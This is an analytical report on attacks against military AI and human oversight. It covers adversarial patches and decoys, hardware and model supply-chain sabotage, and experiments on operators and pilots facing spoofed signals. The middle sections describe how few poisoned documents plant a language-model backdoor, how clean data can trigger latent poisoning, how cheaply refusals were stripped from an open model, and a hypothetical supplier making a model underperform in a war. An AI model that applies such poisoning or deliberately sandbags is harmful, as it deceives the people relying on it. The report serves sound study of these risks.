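R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

- P is the share of its normal performance that the machine keeps under attack. If a vehicle slows from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, P is 0.5.
- T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale.
- The three θs are weights that add up to one.

If P, T and C are all 0.5, R is 2. DARPA hopes to raise R by 40 per cent during each exercise, here to 2.8. With equal weights, the red team could reach that by cutting T and C to about 0.29, without slowing the vehicle any further. A higher score could therefore reflect cheaper attacks rather than more damaging ones, though cheaper attacks also matter in a war.

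SABER won't settle the question about vision-language models, because DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and other foundation models. The software company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had a two-year contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results appear to be public yet, and the work could run into 2028.

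### Decoys, nets and disguised boats

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch is most interesting if it works better than the cheap decoys and camouflage that armies already have. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. A net over a tank requires no knowledge of the enemy's model and keeps working after the enemy updates its software. It also hides the tank from people, whereas a bright pattern on the turret might help them find it.

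Ordinary camouflage can make a vision system mistake one type of vehicle for another, which can be more dangerous than missing a tank. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of 303 pictures of military vehicles under branches, nets and covers that work across several parts of the spectrum. Most of the vehicles are still clearly visible, but similar types are hard to tell apart. The set includes the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90, and a drone that confused the two could attack a friendly tank.

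Disguise has already worked in combat. Reifschneider describes uncrewed Houthi boats in the Red Sea, some converted from fishing boats and some carrying dummies that could pass for a crew. A camera that labels such a boat "fishing boat" makes the same mistake as a human lookout. The radar alarm does not sound either, because both sensors detect a boat.

Reifschneider proposes checking whether the boat moves as its label suggests. In simulations built on recorded traffic, a check on how fast a boat was approaching the port flagged about 95 per cent of boats falsely labelled as pleasure boats that ran straight in at 15 to 20 knots. Combined with a second check, on the boat's speed, it also flagged 12.3 per cent of real pleasure boats, or about 12 false alarms a day in a port that 100 of them approach daily. An attacker can get round both checks by approaching at an angle and turning towards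 the port late. That takes longer, but it can leave the port with only half a minute's warning.

More deception of this kind is likely. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deceiving the enemy is becoming a primary task for uncrewed machines in the US Army's new concept of operations.

### What a person could catch

In an article for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks makes almost the same case for a human check as Alhajjar, but writes only that people can "(hopefully!)" recognise an attack. Whether they are right depends on the method:

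| Method | Effect on the model | Effect on a person who sees the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Strong in the laboratory, but the enemy needs access to the image data | Little or none |
| Printed patch | Strong in one outdoor test, none in another | Little, and the pattern may attract attention |
| Nets and branches | Hide the vehicle or its type | Much the same |
| Dummy or disguised vehicle | Wrong conclusion | Usually the same wrong conclusion |

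A human check helps most against the first two methods, but these have the weakest record in the field. Armies have, by contrast, long used dummies and disguises successfully.

Most of the patch experiments tried to hide a vehicle. When this works, the person who approves strikes has nothing to reject, just as when a poisoned model leaves a target off its list, and only somebody watching the whole video would notice the vehicle. Danks concedes that people often can't do this in surveillance, because there is too much data and a sensor may discard the original image before anyone sees it. Missing a tank spares the enemy but doesn't cause a strike on civilians. The experiments provide much less evidence about the opposite error, in which a model mistakes a bus for a tank. RAND's team considered false detections as well as missed vehicles, but its patches failed in the desert.

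Attackers may also start trying to fool human observers. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing patterns meant to hide soldiers from both detectors and people watching drone video. If such patterns work outdoors, having a person check the same video won't help much. An operator who can compare the video with a thermal image or radar track would have a better chance of spotting the soldiers.

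## Fear of compromised chips, models and training data

An enemy who gets into a drone's supply chain doesn't need to paint or disguise its tanks. The drone's chip, its training pictures, the model its engineers start from and the rest of its software may all come from outside suppliers. Each step gives an enemy an opening, but the evidence that enemies have used these openings is uneven:

| Step | What an enemy could do to the drone | Public evidence |
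|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Add a circuit that shuts down the computer on a signal | Many counterfeits, no confirmed sabotage of an AI chip |
| Delivery | Alter the hardware on its way to the buyer | Confirmed for pagers and network equipment |
| Training data | Teach the model to ignore tanks with a certain marking | Laboratory experiments |
| Base model | Release a free model with a backdoor and wait for a contractor to use it | Laboratory experiments |
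| Other software | Hide a flaw in the code or in an update | Confirmed for ordinary software |

### Chips and other hardware

The best-documented problem with military chips is fraud. In 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in American military supplies over two years, involving more than a million parts. Dealers had typically sold old or inferior chips as new. Such chips can fail and bring down a drone, but an enemy can't choose when that happens.

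Sabotage during manufacture or delivery also happens. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives inside thousands of pagers bought by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, killing and injuring many people. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track its phones, and it bought them from a supplier that Israel secretly controlled. Ten years earlier, leaked documents had shown staff of the US National Security Agency (NSA) opening parcels of American network equipment and adding surveillance devices before foreign customers received them.

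The evidence for spy chips is weaker. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had put tiny chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

A lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a hidden circuit is very hard to find by testing. If the circuit responds to one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Inspectors can look for the circuit itself, but they need the original design to compare the chip with, and a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

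China has the same worry about American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The regulator offered no public proof. But American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to be able to report their location, and the NSA's record makes the suspicion reasonable. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. This also helped China's own chipmakers, so security may not have been the only motive.

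### How much poisoned data an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of data poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. If an enemy had to corrupt a fixed share, poisoning large models would be impractical. The team came from the American AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

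The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. An earlier experiment had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

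The experiment made models write gibberish, which is far from causing a wrong air strike. Users of a decision-support system would notice gibberish at once, and a subtler behaviour might need more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Even the 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

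*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned training data that has no effect until someone adds clean data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the same user name. After this training, the model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed 100,000 clean lists into the training data, it answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that contained the name and to none of the others.

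They explain that the poisoned examples all contain the name, so the model can't learn from those examples alone that the name matters. The clean examples have neither the name nor the German influence, and the contrast teaches the model to connect the two.

The other experiments are closer to military uses. A small image classifier trained with 500 poisoned pictures misread 9.8 per cent of digits carrying a trigger mark. After the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures to the training data, it misread 60.5 per cent. In a third test, clean data raised the share of harmful answers under a particular instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent but hardly changed answers under an ordinary instruction.

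An army that buys its data from several suppliers could miss this kind of poisoning. A contractor might train a trial model on one set of tank pictures, find nothing wrong, and approve the set. If the army then adds its own clean pictures, the combination could create a backdoor that neither set would have produced alone. Testing the finished model is safer, but the testers still have to guess the trigger. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, which is likely if both sets show tanks from the air. However, the models tested were all small, and nobody has shown the effect in a military system.

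Some American officers, like Chinese military writers, want to use data poisoning themselves. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by the army lawyer Major Aaron Conti, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI, even in peacetime. Conti thinks an engineer inside the adversary's team would have the best chance of success but also the highest risk. He considers the United States particularly exposed to data poisoning because it relies on open, commercial and foreign datasets.

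### Chinese models in American products

An enemy could also supply the model itself instead of tampering with its training data. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use these models. The chairmen compare them to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

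A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a case from the House report in which Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. The delivery company DoorDash said that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

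This is good evidence that buyers may not know where a model comes from, but much weaker evidence of sabotage. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. An enemy could have planned that, but it could also be a side effect of training the models to follow Chinese censorship rules. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that agents based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Anyone could exploit this weakness, including China's enemies. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which could be 12 per cent against 1, or 60 against 5.

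Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the NSA and two other agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models by querying them on a huge scale. That would be theft of American technology, which is a different accusation from planting backdoors.

People other than the original developer can also change an open-weight model. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report estimates that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. A middleman could alter an American open-weight model in the same way and pass it on.

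The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's components, and a standard for recording where models come from, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The list would have shown which model Anysphere's product was built on, but it would not reveal a backdoor in a model whose origin is already known.

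### Rules for the Pentagon's own AI

Congress had already addressed military systems in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to set security standards for the AI it buys, covering tampering, data poisoning and other supply-chain risks. It also bars Pentagon systems from using AI made by DeepSeek and certain other companies tied to adversary countries, with some exceptions.

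The Pentagon's rules on software written with AI took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the policy encourages programmers to use AI but treats the code it produces as "unverified input". Programmers remain responsible for that code and must put it through the same security tests as human-written code. They must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. A person must review and approve any change AI makes to a function that matters for safety or security.

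That last rule limits what AI may do, whether the model is American or foreign. An AI tool can rewrite the part of a drone's software that checks whether the drone is inside its permitted area, but a person must approve the new version. Reviewers also look for ordinary bugs, safety problems and copyright trouble, so the Pentagon's concern isn't only enemy action. Code review happens before the battle, so the delay it causes does much less harm than a delay in firing. But the rule doesn't stop the finished drone from choosing its own targets.

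The records can also miss a model's origin. A programmer who used Anysphere's model before anyone had identified its origin would have recorded the American product without knowing that it was built on a Chinese model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon also labelled an American AI developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. The government had previously applied that label only to companies from adversary nations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024.

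According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

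In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

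The government's case is based on a developer's control over its own model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles the company wrote and to refuse some requests. The government argued that a military user can't be sure what such a model will do at a critical moment. A supplier that disagreed with a war could, in theory, train the next version to perform badly in it.

Anthropic answers that its two bans were contract terms, not hidden functions in the software. Once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't see how the military uses it or technically enforce the terms. The two bans were also in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

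The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown that the company met the legal definition. By then the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

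The court thought the government's behaviour showed that it had no real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security just before the designation. His department was still negotiating a contract just afterwards, and it later discussed work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority relied on three facts: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic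 for refusing an essential contract term and had not punished it for its opinions.

The cases differ partly because the laws do, but there is also a deeper disagreement about the nature of the risk. The law in the appeals case covers the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. That plainly includes a Chinese agent who hides a backdoor in a drone, but it includes an American company that openly trains a model to refuse certain requests only if "manipulate" is read broadly. Such a reading could cover almost any AI developer, since nearly all of them do this. Anthropic argues that this reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without having to show bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

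The Pentagon still has a reasonable concern about reliability. If Claude refused to analyse a list of targets during an attack, the officers who needed the analysis would care little whether an enemy or a company policy had caused the refusal. But the Pentagon can deal with that by choosing another supplier, which both sides agree it may do.

The government also described the California designation as narrower than its first announcements suggested. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that, under the designation, contractors could still use Claude to write software for a Pentagon national security system. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a saboteur could do great damage by hiding flaws in such software.

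Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whose AI, or what AI may do

Most of these measures restrict whose AI an army may buy. A ban on DeepSeek keeps a Chinese model out of an American drone but doesn't prevent the drone from using an American model to choose its own targets. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon used a supply-chain law against a supplier that wanted to limit autonomous weapons. The "any lawful use" clause removes suppliers as a possible source of limits, though it doesn't authorise any particular weapon, since Directive 3000.09 still applies.

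Governments have a practical reason to concentrate on suppliers, because an official can check a company's nationality in minutes but may not find a backdoor even after a long search. But nationality is a poor guide to some of the risks. If an enemy plants 250 poisoned documents on the public web, American developers may collect them as easily as Chinese developers. Conti's plan to recruit an engineer inside the enemy's team would also work against a domestic supplier.

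Limiting what a model may do by itself would help no matter who had tampered with it. Suppose a drone may attack only if two models from different suppliers both recognise a tank, and there is a 2 per cent chance that an enemy has compromised each supplier. If the two risks are independent, there is a 0.04 per cent chance that the enemy controls both models. But there is an almost 4 per cent chance that it controls at least one and can block attacks on real tanks. If both suppliers built on the same open-weight model, a single backdoor in that model could defeat both checks.

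Conti links poisoning to human control most directly. He writes that an adversary that stops trusting its targeting algorithms may have to go back to slower human decisions, and he counts this as a success for the side that did the poisoning. Lieutenant General O'Brien feared much the same effect on American forces.

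## Whether human operators catch manipulated data

People who argue for keeping a human in the loop assume that a person will notice when an enemy has manipulated the data. Researchers have tested this by feeding false signals to drone operators and pilots in simulators. Larger studies have measured how people respond to ordinary AI mistakes. People catch many of the false signals, but how many they catch depends heavily on what else they can see.

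### Comparing the map with the camera

In a simulation built by researchers at Duke University, one person supervised several drones on a timed mission, and an attacker could falsify the drones' GPS positions. The map showed each drone at its GPS position, but the drone's camera showed the ground it was actually flying over. When the software prompted a check, the operator opened the video, compared it with the map and reported whether the two matched, which a real drone operator could also do.

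Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, report that operators detected hacking with a success rate above 80 per cent in 65 per cent of the sessions. Wrong judgments about hacking led 17 per cent of the participants to lose at least one drone.

Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, give more detail on tests with the same simulator, in which 36 people made 641 checks:

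| What people compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Overall, operators were wrong in about 17 per cent of checks, weighted by how often they used each method. The differences between the methods may not mean much. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) modelled the operators' behaviour statistically and identified two main strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to the right answer.

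The set-up favoured the operators because the software told them when to check and the video was always genuine. An enemy who jams the video link while spoofing the GPS leaves the operator with nothing to compare with the map. Even with working video, one stretch of farmland looks much like another, so a patient enemy could steer the drone over ground that resembles its planned route.

Elfar and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with software that plans the drone's route and decides when to ask the operator for a check. It bases that decision on how easily a person could confuse the places where the drone might be. In their example mission, the drone needed more than four checks for the software to guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack. Each check takes the operator away from other work, so a person supervising many drones can't check constantly.

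In a small follow-up test, time pressure affected how people compared images. Participants saw a picture of a target area and two other pictures, and had to say which of the two they were less likely to confuse with the target. People with enough time tended to choose the picture from the route that the software had rated safer. People under tight time limits showed no clear preference. They said afterwards that they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to look at the lower one.

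### Airline pilots under false signals

Pilots have more training than most people in dealing with faulty instruments. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues put 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 in a flight simulator and attacked a different safety system on each of three flights. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

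| False signal | First reaction | What pilots did later |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm to pull up, about 500 feet above the ground on a normal landing approach | 20 aborted the landing and 10 landed anyway | 12 switched off the terrain warning system |
| Up to ten aircraft that didn't exist, on a collision course | All but one followed the system's instructions to climb or descend | 26 turned down the collision warnings, and 11 of them switched the system off |
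| A radio beam that guided the aircraft to a point 2 kilometres too far along the runway | 26 aborted the landing and 4 corrected their course by eye | 11 stopped using the landing system entirely |

*Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that pilots switched off the attacked system in 38 per cent of cases. This matches the last column of the table (12 + 11 + 11 = 34 of 90 flights) if giving up on the landing system counts as switching it off.

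Most of the pilots realised something was wrong, but often late. The false landing beam placed the aircraft 107 metres too high, and on average pilots broke off the approach at 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed normal until they saw the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. Several thought they would have struggled to spot the attack in poor visibility. They also considered a beam that ended short of the runway far more dangerous than one that ended too far along it.

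The false aircraft were easier to recognise as fake. Air traffic control couldn't see them, they moved strangely, and some pilots said they normally get one such warning a year at most. Yet pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 instructions to climb or descend before turning the system down, because the rules require them to. Operators who recognise a false signal may therefore still have to act on it if they have no authority to ignore it.

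Each pilot flew alone, but an airliner has two pilots, and a second might have spotted the attacks sooner. Of the 30 pilots, 26 also said the simulator had limited them at least somewhat. But they were taking part in a study of cyber attacks, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a crew on an ordinary flight.

### People who don't suspect an attack

Less experienced pilots did worse. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172, a small propeller plane. They falsified the instruments on three flights in Florida:

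- On the way to an airport in Fort Myers, false distances and headings led towards a different airport nearby.
- On the approach to Tampa in bad weather, the display showed too high a speed and a heading towards the parallel runway.
- After take-off from Daytona Beach, the speed reading dropped to zero.

The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond to the spoofing. Beginners took 52.3 seconds and the most experienced group took 42. A drone diving at 30 metres a second covers 1.4 kilometres in 46.7 seconds, so an operator who took that long to react would usually be too late to stop it.

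All the students seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. This mistake can be harmless if the pilot then stops relying on the instrument, but some students began the wrong emergency procedure and ignored other gauges that were correct. The more experienced students handled the attacks better and were more likely to radio for help. But many students at every level looked for evidence that fitted their first guess. This last finding is tentative because it rests on one observer's judgment of what the students were thinking.

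The test was harder than real flying because the students had no alarms or air traffic controllers to warn them, but easier because the simulator's moving map kept showing their true position. Two of the flights also involved false airspeed readings, which a GPS spoofer couldn't cause in a real Cessna because the plane measures airspeed from air pressure. Durieux and colleagues don't report how many students the attacks fooled overall.

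In *Ghost Injection Attack on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Equipped Drones*, a master's thesis from Tallinn, Alhaddad (2021) tested 50 people who did not know an attack was coming. Most were students, and 39 had never flown a drone. In a simulator, they had to fly a donated organ to a hospital in time to save a patient. After three and a half minutes, a message warned that an aircraft was approaching and told them to land immediately. The message appeared twice more, half a minute apart. The aircraft did not exist, and the message simulated the effect of false radio signals.

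Alhaddad left out one person who landed before the first warning and eight who said the scenario wasn't realistic enough to show what they would really do. Of the other 41, 20 landed and 21 (51 per cent) flew on. The eight had all flown on too, so including them raises the share who ignored the warning to 59 per cent.

Participants could ignore the warning without detecting the attack. Some flew on because the drone's camera showed no other aircraft, which was good reasoning. Others thought the delivery mattered more than the warning, and would presumably have flown on even if the aircraft had been real. All 17 Estonians landed, but only 3 of the 24 participants from other countries did, a difference Alhaddad could not explain. Such a large difference between groups makes it risky to apply one experiment's detection rate to an army.

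### Following and rejecting a machine's advice

Much of the other research concerns ordinary machine error. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output because it comes from a machine, even when it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

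People who knew least about AI changed their answer after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. People's willingness to follow AI thus seems to rise with a little knowledge of it and fall with more.

These figures include both good and bad changes, since half the advice was right. Many participants also had good reason to accept help. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft, barely better than guessing.

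Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken it earlier. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9 per cent.

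Those percentages cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and by then many people had become more familiar with AI.

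Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because the cadets' count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who was already right had nothing to change. The cadets played about 1,180 easier rounds, and 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which suggests about 519 easier rounds with advice. The count covers 516 rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of the apparent aversion.

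*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes a larger study with a more realistic task. Its two experiments involved 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel and a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. The aversion was weaker when the system had features that explained its recommendations.

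This eases the common fear that officers will approve whatever an AI proposes. But officers' aversion to AI advice protects against a corrupted recommendation only by chance, because they also reject sound ones. Whether an AI's explanations help operators catch manipulation depends on the kind of deception. If a poisoned model marks a bus as a tank and highlights the red star on its side as the reason, an operator can see the mistake, but if a model highlights the gun barrel and tracks of a good dummy tank, the explanation makes the deception more convincing.

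### Why machine errors are a poor test of deception

In the aircraft test, the machine's advice could be wrong, but the picture was always genuine, so participants could check the advice by looking carefully at the wings and tail. An enemy who builds a dummy tank or poisons a decision-support system can leave operators without reliable evidence to check against.

Errors were also far more common than they would be in a system that an army had chosen to use, and people soon learn to be careful when half of the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more mistakes of this kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A model with a long record of being right may therefore give an enemy the best opportunity. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the advice came from a source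 that had supposedly been tested extensively. Relying more on a tested source is sensible when errors are random, but it becomes dangerous if an enemy has found a trick that the testers missed.

A low score for automation bias doesn't prove that someone is good at spotting errors, because a participant who never changed an answer would avoid all wrong advice without detecting any of it. Random errors also fall on easy and hard cases alike, whereas an enemy can choose the hard ones by attacking at night, in fog, or when the operator is busy with another drone.

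The simulator experiments tested deception more directly, but their participants were mainly students and airline pilots, and most of the attacks involved navigation or collision warnings. None of these experiments asked trained weapon operators to spot a dummy tank or the effects of poisoned data. Kahn and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the evidence on how militaries interact with AI "remains limited". The Australian Army Research Centre ended its pilot study of AI-supported battlefield decisions by recommending more rigorous experiments.

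### When most alarms are false

Even an operator who is good at detecting attacks will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an operator reviews 100,000 radar tracks and an enemy has spoofed 1 in 1,000 of them. The operator catches 80 per cent of the spoofed tracks but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. The share of alarms that are real is

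pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of tracks that are spoofed, d is the chance of catching a spoofed track, and f is the chance of wrongly flagging a genuine one. The operator catches 80 of the 100 spoofed tracks but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine ones, so only about 1.6 per cent of the alarms are real.

The check still has some value because it reduces the share of spoofed tracks from 1 in 1,000 among all tracks to about 1 in 4,750 among those the operator accepts. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the crew does with flagged tracks. The 4,995 false alarms are a nuisance if a colleague reviews them, but a crew that ignores every flagged track could miss a real missile.

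Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help:

| Change | Spoofed tracks caught | Genuine tracks flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| A more suspicious operator catches 90 per cent but wrongly flags 15 per cent | 90 of 100 | 14,985 | 0.6% |
| A better display cuts wrong flags to 0.5 per cent | 80 of 100 | About 500 | 14% |
| A second, independent check with the same accuracy must agree before anyone raises an alarm | 64 of 100 | About 250 | 20% |
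| The enemy spoofs 1 track in 10 | 8,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 | 64% |

Telling operators to be more suspicious is the least attractive of these changes, because it catches ten more spoofed tracks but rejects 9,990 more genuine ones. Reducing false alarms does much more to make an alarm believable, although the second check also misses 16 more spoofed tracks. The problem of false alarms is greater in nuclear early warning, where real attacks are even rarer.

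The experiments can't supply realistic values for this calculation because participants faced attacks far more often than once in a thousand times. In the Duke and Oxford tests, a person who suspected an attack had a good chance of being right. On an ordinary shift, when attacks are rare, the same person would usually be wrong and might stop raising the alarm.

### What helps people notice

An independent source of evidence probably matters most for catching manipulated data. Duke's operators had genuine video, and the airline pilots had runway lights and air traffic controllers, but the crew of the spoofed yacht relied on a chart that plotted the yacht's position from the false signal. Two screens that depend on the same GPS receiver are not independent sources.

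People also need time to use that evidence. Decision-support systems can reduce that time because they let an army find more targets faster, as an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. A team that reviews 50 targets one by one in a ten-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If software raises the number to 500 and the team stays the same size, it has 72 seconds for each, slightly longer than the student pilots needed just to react.

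Training is promising, though these studies give only indirect evidence that it works. Experience helped the student pilots, but they still blamed a broken instrument first. Durieux and colleagues want flight schools to teach students about GPS spoofing specifically. Of the 30 airline pilots, 28 thought simulator training for cyber attacks could be valuable, although they said so to the researcher who had just run the experiment. Some also worried that badly designed training would teach pilots to distrust working instruments.

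A specific warning can also help. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an attack on navigation signals reduced pilots' ability to monitor their instruments, and a warning partly made up for this. An operator who receives a good warning learns that p in the calculation above has risen, so a suspicious track deserves more attention. Operators learn very little from a warning that stays in force for months.

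### Making crews distrust good systems

An enemy can benefit from even a brief deception. In the Oxford experiment, none of the 12 pilots who switched off the terrain warning said they would trust it again later in the flight. After the false aircraft, 29 of the 30 pilots felt at least some distrust of the collision warnings, and one compared the effect to "crying wolf". The pilots had judged the alarms correctly, but many ended the flight with less protection than they started with.

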